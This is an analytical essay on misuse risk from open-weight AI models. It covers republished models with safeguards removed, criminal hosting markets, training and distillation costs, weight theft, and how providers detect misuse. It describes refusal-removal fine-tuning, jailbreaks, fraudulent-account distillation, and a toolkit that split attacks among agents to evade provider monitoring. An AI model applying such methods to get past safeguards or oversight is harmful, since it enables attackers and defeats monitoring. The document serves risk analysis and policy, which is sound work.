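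Some unrestricted versions derive from the strongest open models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro a week before Stokel-Walker's article appeared on November 11, and by then one uploader was already advertising an unrestricted version. In early October, Hugging Face had taken down a version of GLM-5.3 that the same person had marketed for offensive hacking. Another version from that uploader stayed up, with a claimed refusal rate of 7.5% on harmful requests, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it.

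Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to gain unauthorized access to computers, but a model without safeguards does not necessarily have that purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the process just turns a model into "an answering machine". The security expert Alan Woodward accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but saw a difference between that and handing the result to everyone. People who could never have modified a model themselves gain more from downloading a modified one than a professional team, which only saves a little work.

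Relying on a stranger's copy of a model carries some risk, but probably too little to deter many criminals. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all of Hugging Face's nearly 3.3 million public model repositories and found five malicious models, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. The model files in the main campaign contained hidden software that could give an outsider control of a Windows computer.

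### Saxe's forecast of a market in hosted models

Users of a republished model don't have to remove its safeguards themselves, but they still need the chips and the skill to run it. Shortly after GLM-5.2's release, Joshua Saxe predicted in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals would solve this problem as they have solved others, by selling to each other. He expects a "dark economy" in which some run strong open models on their own hardware and sell access over the internet, while others sell harnesses. Criminals already sell each other malware, stolen passwords and access to hacked networks, and some sell AI services.

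Before GLM-5.2, attackers could use closed models through fake accounts and carefully worded requests, but the provider kept logs that could later expose their methods and targets to investigators. Saxe thinks this risk held many of them back. GLM-5.2 could do long hacking jobs, and someone could run it on eight H200s "in a warehouse somewhere" with no provider watching.

Such a market would let weaker attackers use the largest models without having to run them, since one well-resourced actor could do that and sell access. Suppose a seller pays $8,100 a week to rent the 16 chips from the earlier example and shares them among 50 customers. The hardware then costs about $160 per customer per week. An amateur could afford that even with a large markup, and would need no skill with AI beyond writing requests. Heavy users would get less out of it, since all 50 customers would share the speed of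 one system.

The customer would also give up some of the secrecy that made open weights attractive. A criminal host can keep logs too, and may cheat its customers, blackmail them or lose its servers to the police. Cautious attackers with enough money would still have reason to run their own model, so the market would mainly help attackers who couldn't run one themselves.

Saxe's account of GLM-5.2 was partly too generous. He cited reports that it was as good or nearly as good as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 at the kind of work hackers do, but it performed closer to Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in AISI's tests. Still, he dates the arrival of AI that can carry out long tasks to Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 matched that model on The Last Ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since gone well past that level.

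A commenter on the essay was surprised that malicious users had not adopted DeepSeek's V4 models, which had already seemed powerful enough. The commenter suggested that large models were still hard to deploy and that outside hosts might be monitoring their customers. A criminal hosting service would solve the deployment problem, but customers would still have to trust the seller not to monitor them.

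## Who could train, copy or steal an equivalent model

A criminal who runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on rented chips, or buys access from someone who does, depends on Moonshot having published the weights. Some organizations don't need anyone to publish a model, because they could train an equally good one, copy much of one through distillation or steal the weights. To estimate how many could train one, we start with the cost of computing.

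### What a training run costs

Researchers measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars with a simple formula:

*cost = total FLOP ÷ FLOP one chip performs per hour × price of a chip-hour*

The EU's AI Act puts extra requirements on developers when a training run reaches 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. Nvidia's H800, a slightly weaker version of the H100, can in theory perform 989 trillion operations a second, but Denain and Wu assume that most training gets only 15% to 35% of that. At 25% and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 11.2 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. Across their ranges for efficiency and price, the cost runs from $12 million to $56 million.

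That pays for the final run, the one that produces the released model. Before it, a developer runs experiments, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research computing went to final runs:

| Company | Period | Spending on research computing | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
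| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.AI | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

At these shares, a developer whose final run costs $100 million would spend between $440 million and $1 billion on computing in total. A latecomer should need fewer experiments because it can see what worked for others. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.AI's share is not, and three companies are too few to tell whether it holds generally.

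Staff cost less than computing but are harder to find. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A hundred people at DeepSeek's rates would cost $10 million to $20 million a year, which many companies could pay. The team doesn't always have to be large. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. But they were experts, and a ransomware gang can't openly recruit such people. Good training data is also expensive, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it.

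The 10^25 run would occupy about 3,900 chips for four months, a small fraction of the world's supply. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), was using 615,000. Epoch AI estimates that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Developers can also rent chips, as MiniMax does from cloud companies for all of its research.

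An actor has to buy its own chips if cloud companies refuse to serve it or if it can't risk them noticing the run. At $25,000 per H100, 3,900 chips cost about $98 million, more than four times the rental bill for the run. For a $100 million run, the chips alone would cost about $430 million.

### How many developers have done it

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. They came from 12 developers, none of them a criminal or terrorist group. Seven of the developers were American, three were Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Z.AI), and the other two were Mistral in France and Aramco, the Saudi state oil company.

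Twelve is a low estimate of how many could train such a model. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models, its list would not include a secret military model, and some companies with enough money and chips have never tried. The list is also more than a year old. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses a newer count, drawn from Epoch AI's database in August 2026, that still put nearly all the computing behind leading models in the United States and China.

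*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The 12 developers Epoch AI counted had produced an average of almost three such models each. At that ratio, the forecast implies 37 to 111 developers, though the number will probably be lower because established companies keep releasing new models. Even 111 developers would be far fewer than the number of people who can download a model's weights.

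Passing a computing threshold also doesn't guarantee a strong model. Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size, and DeepSeek-R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests with perhaps a tenth of the computing power.

### How fast the cost falls

Better training methods, data and chips make any given level of ability cheaper to reach each year. If a capability costs $100 million to train today and the cost falls threefold a year, it will cost $33 million after one year and $11 million after two. In general:

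*cost after t years = cost today ÷ (yearly factor)^t*

The threefold rate comes from language models released between 2012 and 2023, for which the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. More recent estimates are faster and much less certain. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, the author's best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing between 2023 and 2025. Depending on how one averages the results, the rate was 16-fold or 60-fold. Its author expected about 20-fold over the following year. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.)

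The table shows how much the choice of rate matters.

| Years from now | Twofold a year | Threefold | Tenfold | Twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $50 million | $33 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| 2 | $25 million | $11 million | $1 million | $250,000 |
| 3 | $13 million | $3.7 million | $100,000 | $12,500 |
| 4 | $6.3 million | $1.2 million | $10,000 | $625 |

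The figure in the table's bottom right corner is not believable. The essay's author similarly doubted the tenfold rate, because it implies that efficiency rose a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs don't look so different. Some of the measured gain also appears only in large training runs. In one experiment the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that scale. An actor with a small budget would therefore save less than the table suggests.

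MIRI's measure is the closest to what an imitator would experience, since it tracks how few resources anyone has needed to match an existing ability. But it may partly reflect developers training on the outputs of stronger models, and an imitator without access to one could not count on the same rate.

These estimates cover methods and data, but better chips also lower the cost. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in methods, that would reduce the cost of the $100 million capability to about $5 million after two years, instead of $11 million.

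Meanwhile, the cost of training the leading models has been rising 3.5-fold a year. If that continues, a frontier run that costs $100 million today will be succeeded in two years by one that costs $1.2 billion. The actor with $11 million will then be able to build today's model but not the leading model of that time.

### Who falls within each budget

At $100 million for the final training run, at most a few dozen companies and governments could afford to train an equivalent model. The table groups them by what they would lack for that run alone.

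| Actor | Can it pay for a $100 million run? | What else stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American and Chinese developers | Yes | Little, though Chinese companies have fewer chips |
| Large companies outside AI, wealthy governments | Yes | Experienced staff |
| A sanctioned state with a large hacking budget | Probably | Chips and staff |
| A ransomware group spending $4 million a year | Not for about three years, at a threefold decline | Staff, and a cloud company willing to rent it chips |
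| A criminal syndicate with $1 million | Not for about four years | The same |
| A lone professional with $10,000 | Not for more than eight years | Everything |

North Korea has money but few chips. RAND cites estimates that it spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. That would cover a $100 million training run several times over, but sanctions stop it from openly renting or buying 17,000 advanced chips. Among terrorist groups, Aum Shinrikyo spent nearly as much as such a run would cost on its $69 million sarin program, but most plots cost a tiny fraction of that.

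Criminals have little reason to wait for training to get cheaper while other people keep releasing models. A syndicate with $1 million would wait four years at the threefold rate, two years at the tenfold rate and 18 months at the twentyfold rate. Open models have recently taken four to seven months to match closed ones in hacking. The syndicate will therefore almost always get a new ability from a released model long before it could train its own.

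Falling training costs limit what a developer achieves by withholding weights. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a novice could eventually afford to train a similar model. If costs fall threefold a year, keeping a $100 million model closed delays a syndicate with $1 million by about four years, provided nobody else releases an equivalent. If they fall tenfold a year, the delay is two years.

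### Distillation as a cheaper route

A company can distill a closed model without breaking into anything, by sending it many prompts and training a weaker model on the answers. The company can also have the closed model grade the weaker model's attempts, and train on those grades.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described three such campaigns against its Claude models, which it does not sell in China. Together they involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and such reasoning makes good training material. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

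Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported frequent attempts to copy Gemini by private companies and researchers around the world. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google detected the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning.

Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). By September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to the radio station WDEZ. Such campaigns are hard to block because a gray market sells Chinese customers access to American models at 70% to 90% below the official price. Students and hobbyists also buy this access, and some sellers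 pass their customers' logs to AI developers.

How much copying saves is disputed. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data. Epoch AI gives a more modest estimate, based on thin evidence, that distillation probably cuts the computing needed for broad ability several-fold but not tenfold. MiniMax's spending is also evidence against the agencies' view, because more than three-quarters of its research computing went to work other than final training runs. That is odd for a company that mainly copies, although generating and processing distilled data may account for part of it. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for the export controls that it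 says its findings support.

The data for distillation can be cheap. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, that much data would cost $60,000, well within a criminal syndicate's budget. The 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected from Claude would cost $1.5 million at the same price.

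Even so, distillation leaves gaps that money for tokens can't fill:

- The distiller needs a capable model to train. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, whose weights were public. A criminal group would have to do something similar, so this alternative to a new release would itself depend on an older one.
- Small copies lose ability. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. A copy with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.
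- Copying answers doesn't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own trial and error. Long tasks such as breaking into a network depend heavily on it. The distiller still has to build practice environments and pay for the training.
- A developer can keep its best model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or train it to refuse. A model that won't write an exploit gives the distiller no exploit to copy, though its general programming skill may still carry over.

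Anthropic adds that distilling at scale takes advanced chips, so the successful distillers are mostly companies that could already train a decent model. They still matter to weaker attackers because they often publish the resulting model. The three US agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot then published K3's weights, so a fraud gang that could never have run such a distillation campaign could download the model.

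### Who could steal the weights

RAND's experts scored the feasibility of 38 methods of theft for each tier of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5. Eight methods scored 1 for every tier up to OC3, the level of criminal syndicates, but higher for the state-backed operations at OC4 or OC5. So up to 30 of the methods don't require state backing. The experts agreed fairly well about the three lower tiers and much less about the top two, whose best methods are secret.

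The scores are easy to misread as the odds of getting away with a model. Each one describes a single operation using a single method, which counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights. A real theft may take several steps. If a syndicate needs three and has a 30% chance at each, it succeeds less than 3% of the time. But if 40 such groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about two in three. (The numbers are invented, but RAND makes the same point about repeated attempts.)

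The experts also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only widely available defenses. A leading AI developer should be harder to steal from. RAND described five security levels, each meant to withstand the attacker tier of the same number, so a company at the third level should stop most syndicates but not a determined state. The size of a frontier model also makes theft harder, because its weights take up terabytes and someone may notice that much data being transferred out.

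However, national security officials told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed hackers it tracked in 2025, but this is weak evidence about attackers it doesn't see. A developer would also struggle to resist its own country's intelligence services.

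A thief can take know-how instead of weights. In RAND's later study, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts rated getting know-how through people, such as from careless conversations and conference talks, as highly feasible for every tier of attacker, including amateurs. A thief with this know-how can skip some experiments but must still do the final training run, so it mainly helps organizations that already have chips and researchers.

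### Who has least need of a release

A release adds the least to what large AI companies and powerful states can do. They are most of the actors that can train or steal a strong model, so they could get a similar one without the release. They may still download the released model, since it saves a developer the cost and time of training and lets an intelligence service use one of its few top-priority operations for something else. A gang that could neither train nor steal such a model gets an ability it didn't have.

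If a state could get an equivalent model only by stealing it, its gain from an open release shrinks only in proportion to its chance of success. Suppose a state's hackers can find 10 software flaws a month with an older open model and would find 30 with a new one. If they have a 25% chance of stealing the new model, they can expect to find 15 a month without a release. Publishing the weights would then let them find 15 more a month, compared with 20 more if theft were impossible. A state with good hackers but few chips can therefore still gain a lot.

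Insiders don't fit this pattern well. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk, and an employee with access to the weights may need neither money nor hacking skill to steal them. That employee probably can't run a model that needs 26 H200s, but could post it online or sell it to someone who can run it.

Leaks have made more model weights public than any known theft by a state. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. The clear case is Meta's LLaMA in March 2023. The other is a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Neither leak required a top-tier attacker, and both let anyone download the files, as a release would. A leak therefore helps the same weak actors as a release, even though almost none of them could have caused it.

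Poorly secured developers create a similar exception. Their defenses may be close to those of the average company in RAND's exercise, which would put theft within a syndicate's reach. If their models trail the best open ones, a thief gains nothing over downloading an open model. The danger comes when a stronger model is poorly protected, such as one built by a start-up that catches up quickly through distillation, or a copy held by a customer or partner. RAND's list of methods includes looking for these less protected copies.

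## The argument that moderately resourced attackers gain most

A state with its own AI laboratories gains little from a new open-weight model because it already has something similar. A novice with a laptop may also gain little, but for the opposite reason: the novice has nothing similar and can't do much with the weights. If both claims are right, the attackers who gain most lie somewhere in between. The argument has three premises:

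1. The weakest attackers cannot make full use of the weights.
2. The strongest attackers already have models about as good as the released one.
3. Some attackers in between can use the weights well and have no equivalent.

The conclusion depends on the third premise. If older open models already gave moderately resourced attackers most of what a new one offers, no attackers would gain much from the new one.

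The scores below are invented. They rate, from 0 to 100, how well each attacker could carry out a harmful project with its next-best access and then with the released weights.

| Attacker | Without the release | With the release | Gain | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 6 | 8 | 2 | 33% |
| Skilled individual | 20 | 35 | 15 | 75% |
| Criminal group | 40 | 60 | 20 | 50% |
| Sanctioned state | 50 | 75 | 25 | 50% |
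| Leading AI state | 93 | 95 | 2 | 2% |

The sanctioned state, which has capable hackers but few advanced chips, gains the most points. It is "moderately resourced" only compared with the United States or China. The skilled individual gains the most in percentage terms.

Many projects either succeed or fail, so what matters is whether the release lifts an attacker past the score the project requires. If a project requires a score of 30, the release makes it possible only for the skilled individual, since the stronger attackers could do it already. At 55, it becomes possible for the criminal group and the sanctioned state, and at 70 only for the sanctioned state. Harder projects therefore move the peak towards stronger attackers. (The scores describe one attacker of each kind. Total harm also depends on how many there are.)

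### Where developers expect the most help to go

Several AI developers accept parts of this argument, and they tend to worry about weaker attackers for biological weapons and stronger ones for hacking. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google still expects low- to medium-resourced actors to get the most help with CBRN weapons. For hacking, it says well-resourced states might be interested in a very capable model. OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk concerns novices who want to create known threats. But in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations.

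Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction for biological and chemical weapons. For known weapons, it focuses on individuals and small groups with limited resources. For novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, it focuses on moderately resourced programs, such as teams backed by experts. This fits the invented scores, where a harder project shifts the largest gain to attackers with more resources.

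Tse and colleagues instead think well-resourced actors pose most of the misuse risk from the largest open models. But their top tier of actors has resources comparable to a model developer's. Such an attacker might be able to train a similar model, so it could be the most dangerous user of the weights and still gain little from their release.

*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) describes gains for all attackers but does not say who gains most. People with basic technical knowledge can attempt attacks that were previously beyond them, criminal syndicates can grow with less overhead, and states can work faster. The paper does not measure these gains, and they are consistent with the argument that moderately resourced attackers gain most.

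The companies' statements about biology also concern uplift, not the gain from a release. Google compares what people could do with a model to what they could do without generative AI. For known weapons, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 compares the model's help to what people could do with the tools available in 2023. Neither baseline includes recent open models. Google considers what other public models can do only later, when it judges whether a deployment's remaining risk is acceptable.

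### Anthropic's judgment of Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its CBRN-4 threshold, the ability to substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs. That help might be designing a novel weapon, greatly speeding up the work or greatly lowering technical barriers.

Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, but called this conclusion "less clear" than it would like. It warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out that later models cross the threshold. Zhang's report that Anthropic could not confidently rule out such help is somewhat stronger than the system card's conclusion.

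Anthropic relied mainly on trials with people because the model scored so highly on automated tests that the tests could no longer rule much out. In one trial, experts with PhDs wrote reports on novel biological methods. Those with the model did about twice as well as those without it, but reviewers did not broadly consider any single plan likely to succeed. In another, experts using the model to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus still made an average of 5.6 critical errors. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average of 1.8 or more would count as evidence that the model was below the threshold.

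Specialists who tested the model found it useful for summarizing research and generating ideas, but it presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence. This supports the first premise, because a team of experts can discard the bad ideas, while a novice may spend months pursuing one.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had a limited understanding of the attackers and which abilities mattered to them, partly because it could not get some of the relevant information. It might therefore have been testing for the wrong kind of help. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but thought Anthropic's process for making such decisions was breaking down.

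Publishing the weights of Opus 4.6, a closed model, could also have helped a skilled team. Anthropic removed some training data to make the model less dangerous, and considers it plausible that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could undo this by fine-tuning the model, which a novice probably could not do.

### OpenAI's test of a capable attacker

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker who knows how to train AI models, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. This attacker fits the third premise but is a rich example, with a budget that belongs in RAND's OC4, the tier for many intelligence agencies.

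The team first trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for answering unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. For biology, the team then used public and internal data to train the model to research questions with a web browser. For hacking, the team trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles solved by breaking into deliberately vulnerable software.

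The comparison models represented what the attacker could have used instead. Three were open (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), and the fourth was OpenAI's closed model o3. The biology tests used o3 without its refusals, to approximate what an attacker might achieve by jailbreaking a closed model or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. The hacking tests used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

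On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It trailed o3 on every hacking test. In five simulated networks, all the models scored zero unless the researchers gave them hints.

The team concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

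The imagined attacker gained little because it already had good alternatives. It had almost no reason to switch to gpt-oss if it could get around o3's safeguards, and otherwise it gained a few points over DeepSeek's model. That gain may be overstated, because the team did not give the rival open models the same malicious training. But the team also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss.

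The study tested only one kind of attacker, so it can't show which kind gains most, but it does cast some doubt on the first premise. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser, and the specialized hacking training made little difference. Weaker attackers could have downloaded a version without refusals and connected it to a browser themselves. Without the extra training in research, they would probably still have gotten most of the benefit.

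Money mattered more when an attacker could retry many times. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. A well-resourced attacker could afford that many attempts when using its own machines to search public software for flaws, but on a victim's live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

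The hacking results are out of date, since Kimi K3 has completed a whole attack on a simulated network. Skill may also matter more in long attacks like this, because someone has to keep the model working for hours.

### What moves the peak

Each of the last three columns below changes one assumption behind the original scores. These numbers are also invented.

| Attacker | Original gain | Someone hosts the new model for others | The model is too large for most to run | Closed services are easy to evade |
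|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Skilled individual | 15 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Criminal group | 20 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Sanctioned state | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Leading AI state | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first premise is weaker if someone else removes the safeguards and hosts the model, because a novice then needs neither chips nor skill with AI. In the table, hosting raises the novice's score with the release from 8 to 28, and the skilled individual becomes the attacker who gains most, at 30 points.

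But criminals can host older models too. If a seller already offered one that gave the novice a score of 22, the new release would add six points instead of 22. Hosting may therefore give weak attackers one large gain from the first strong open model and a smaller gain from each upgrade.

Novices also lack things that a hosted model can't supply, such as laboratory skill or a way to launder money. In an earlier trial described by Anthropic, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Plans written with Claude Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those written with only the internet, but every plan contained critical failures. A weak attacker's plans can therefore improve a great deal without bringing them much closer to a working weapon.

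Very large models have the opposite effect. If only states can run the new model well, the sanctioned state still gains 25 points, but the criminal group's gain falls to eight. Hardware costs exclude fewer attackers than Tse and colleagues suggest, though, because an attacker can rent enough chips to run a compressed version of one of the largest open models for about $8,100 a week. A lack of skill probably excludes more attackers, but using a hosted model removes much of that barrier.

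If the safeguards on closed services are easy to evade, moderately resourced attackers gain less from an open-weight release. In the last column, the criminal group can already reach a score of 56 through stolen accounts and jailbreaks, so the release adds only four points. OpenAI made the same assumption in its study by using a version of o3 without refusals as one of its comparison models.

How hard it is to evade a closed service's safeguards also depends on the task. Anthropic uses separate filters to block help with known chemical and biological weapons, and pays outside testers up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works generally against those filters. As of February 2026, it had not extended them to everything a program developing novel weapons might ask, partly because that could obstruct useful medical research. A moderately resourced program might therefore have got more help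 from the closed model than a novice asking about a known pathogen would, which would reduce its gain from an open release, although the program would still have had to trust an American company with a record of its questions.

The second premise also has a weakness, because it treats a state as a single attacker. An AI company may have a model that scores 93 while a military unit or regional police force in the same country has no access to it. The unit or force's next-best access might be an older open model, so its gain could be closer to the sanctioned state's 25 points than to the leading AI state's two.

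## How misuse is discovered and what stays unseen

Records of real misuse could help show whether attackers with moderate resources gain most from open weights. But much of what the public knows comes from companies that monitor their own closed models. When an attacker runs an open model on private hardware, outsiders usually learn of it only because the attacker made a mistake. Counts of known cases therefore probably understate the misuse of open models, and nobody has measured by how much.

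| Source of evidence | Attackers it can reveal | Models it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' account logs | Anyone who uses the service, from amateurs to state spies | The provider's own models, mostly closed |
| Servers and files that attackers leave exposed | Careless attackers | Any |
| Keys, prompts and model names inside malware | Authors of malware that calls on a model while it runs | Mostly models that someone else hosts |
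| Criminal forums | Criminals who advertise or ask for advice | Any, if the poster is telling the truth |
| Leaked documents | Organizations that keep written records, such as contractors and large gangs | Any |
| Military papers and procurement notices | Armed forces that publish them | Any that the authors choose to name |
| Internet scans and decoy servers | People looking for unprotected AI servers | Mostly open |

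### Account logs

Anthropic finds suspicious accounts through detection software, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related abuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample includes only banned accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail about what they did, so it probably leaves out many attackers whom Anthropic stopped early.

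Logs are one of the few sources that regularly expose skilled state hackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group has linked Gemini use to groups backed by North Korea, Iran, China and Russia. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers suspected state spies and lone criminals, but Anthropic says these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. They therefore can't show what share of attackers are spies or petty criminals.

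Apart from one distillation campaign, none of Anthropic's cases involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic cites the safeguards on those models as an explanation. Attackers may also have avoided the models, or Anthropic may have missed the abuse.

A provider can miss misuse of its own service. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes a hacking toolkit that split each attack among more than a dozen AI agents, so that no single request looked like an attack. Biasini's team at the security firm Cisco Talos found almost no sign that the models had refused. Attackers can also pose as a real customer. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals spent about three weeks using a stolen API key, the code that identifies a customer's software to an AI service.

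Google's reports draw on its own logs and also on Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins for victims, as Google Threat Intelligence Group explained in May 2026. Investigators can see what an attacker did inside a victim's network, but that may give no hint of the model the attacker used.

### Attackers' mistakes

In early 2026 a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), Amazon found a public server where the attacker had left tools, attack plans and victims' data unencrypted. The files showed that the attacker had used at least two commercial AI services. Other researchers counted 1,402 files on the server, including prompt histories from Claude and logs pointing to DeepSeek, according to Computing's *AI-powered hacker breaches 600 FortiGate firewalls,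 Amazon warns*.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, got a similar view of an attacker in China because the attacker's own AI agent made a mistake. The agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model, started a file server in the attacker's home directory, which exposed passwords for AI services, lists of targets and records of the agent's work. However, the attacker had limited what OpenAI's coding tool Codex stored locally, and Unit 42 recovered none of its chats.

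That attacker used DeepSeek's model through the company's own paid service, and could have done so even if DeepSeek had never published the weights. The case shows misuse of an open-weight developer's model, but it doesn't show that the attacker gained anything from the release of the weights. Any count of "open model" cases has to separate attackers who run the weights themselves from those who use the model through a company.

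Biasini's team collected prompts that attackers had typed into AI coding tools. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) says the attackers had accidentally exposed these logs online and mostly used closed models. That result was likely because the logs came from tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which normally rely on cloud models. One attacker, however, abandoned a model that refused and finished the job with an uncensored one.

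Investigators sometimes learn that an attacker used AI only because the attacker made a mistake. VoidLink, a malware framework of more than 88,000 lines, looked like months of work by a team. But its developer exposed files showing that one person had built it in under a week with a commercial AI coding tool, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026). A skilled attacker who wrote malware with a self-hosted model and made no such mistake would leave investigators even less evidence.

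### Malware, forums and documents

Some malware sends requests to a model while it runs, and its code may contain an API key or the text of the prompts. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, describes a search through a year of files on VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious software. Their team at SentinelOne found over 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had leaked their keys, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*.

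Searching for keys works because most attackers use commercial services. Malware that calls a model on the attacker's own server doesn't need a commercial key, so this search can miss it. The team also searched for prompts, which can expose malware whatever model it uses, if the prompts are stored in the file. But neither search finds ordinary malware that someone wrote with AI's help.

Malware can also link a state to an open model. APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used a program that sent its requests through the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Google Cloud.

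Forums reveal interest in open models even when no provider could see it. For example, Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* includes an advertisement on the hacking forum Dread for an uncensored model. Check Point Research gets most of its observable evidence from forums but warns that more capable attackers leave far fewer traces there.

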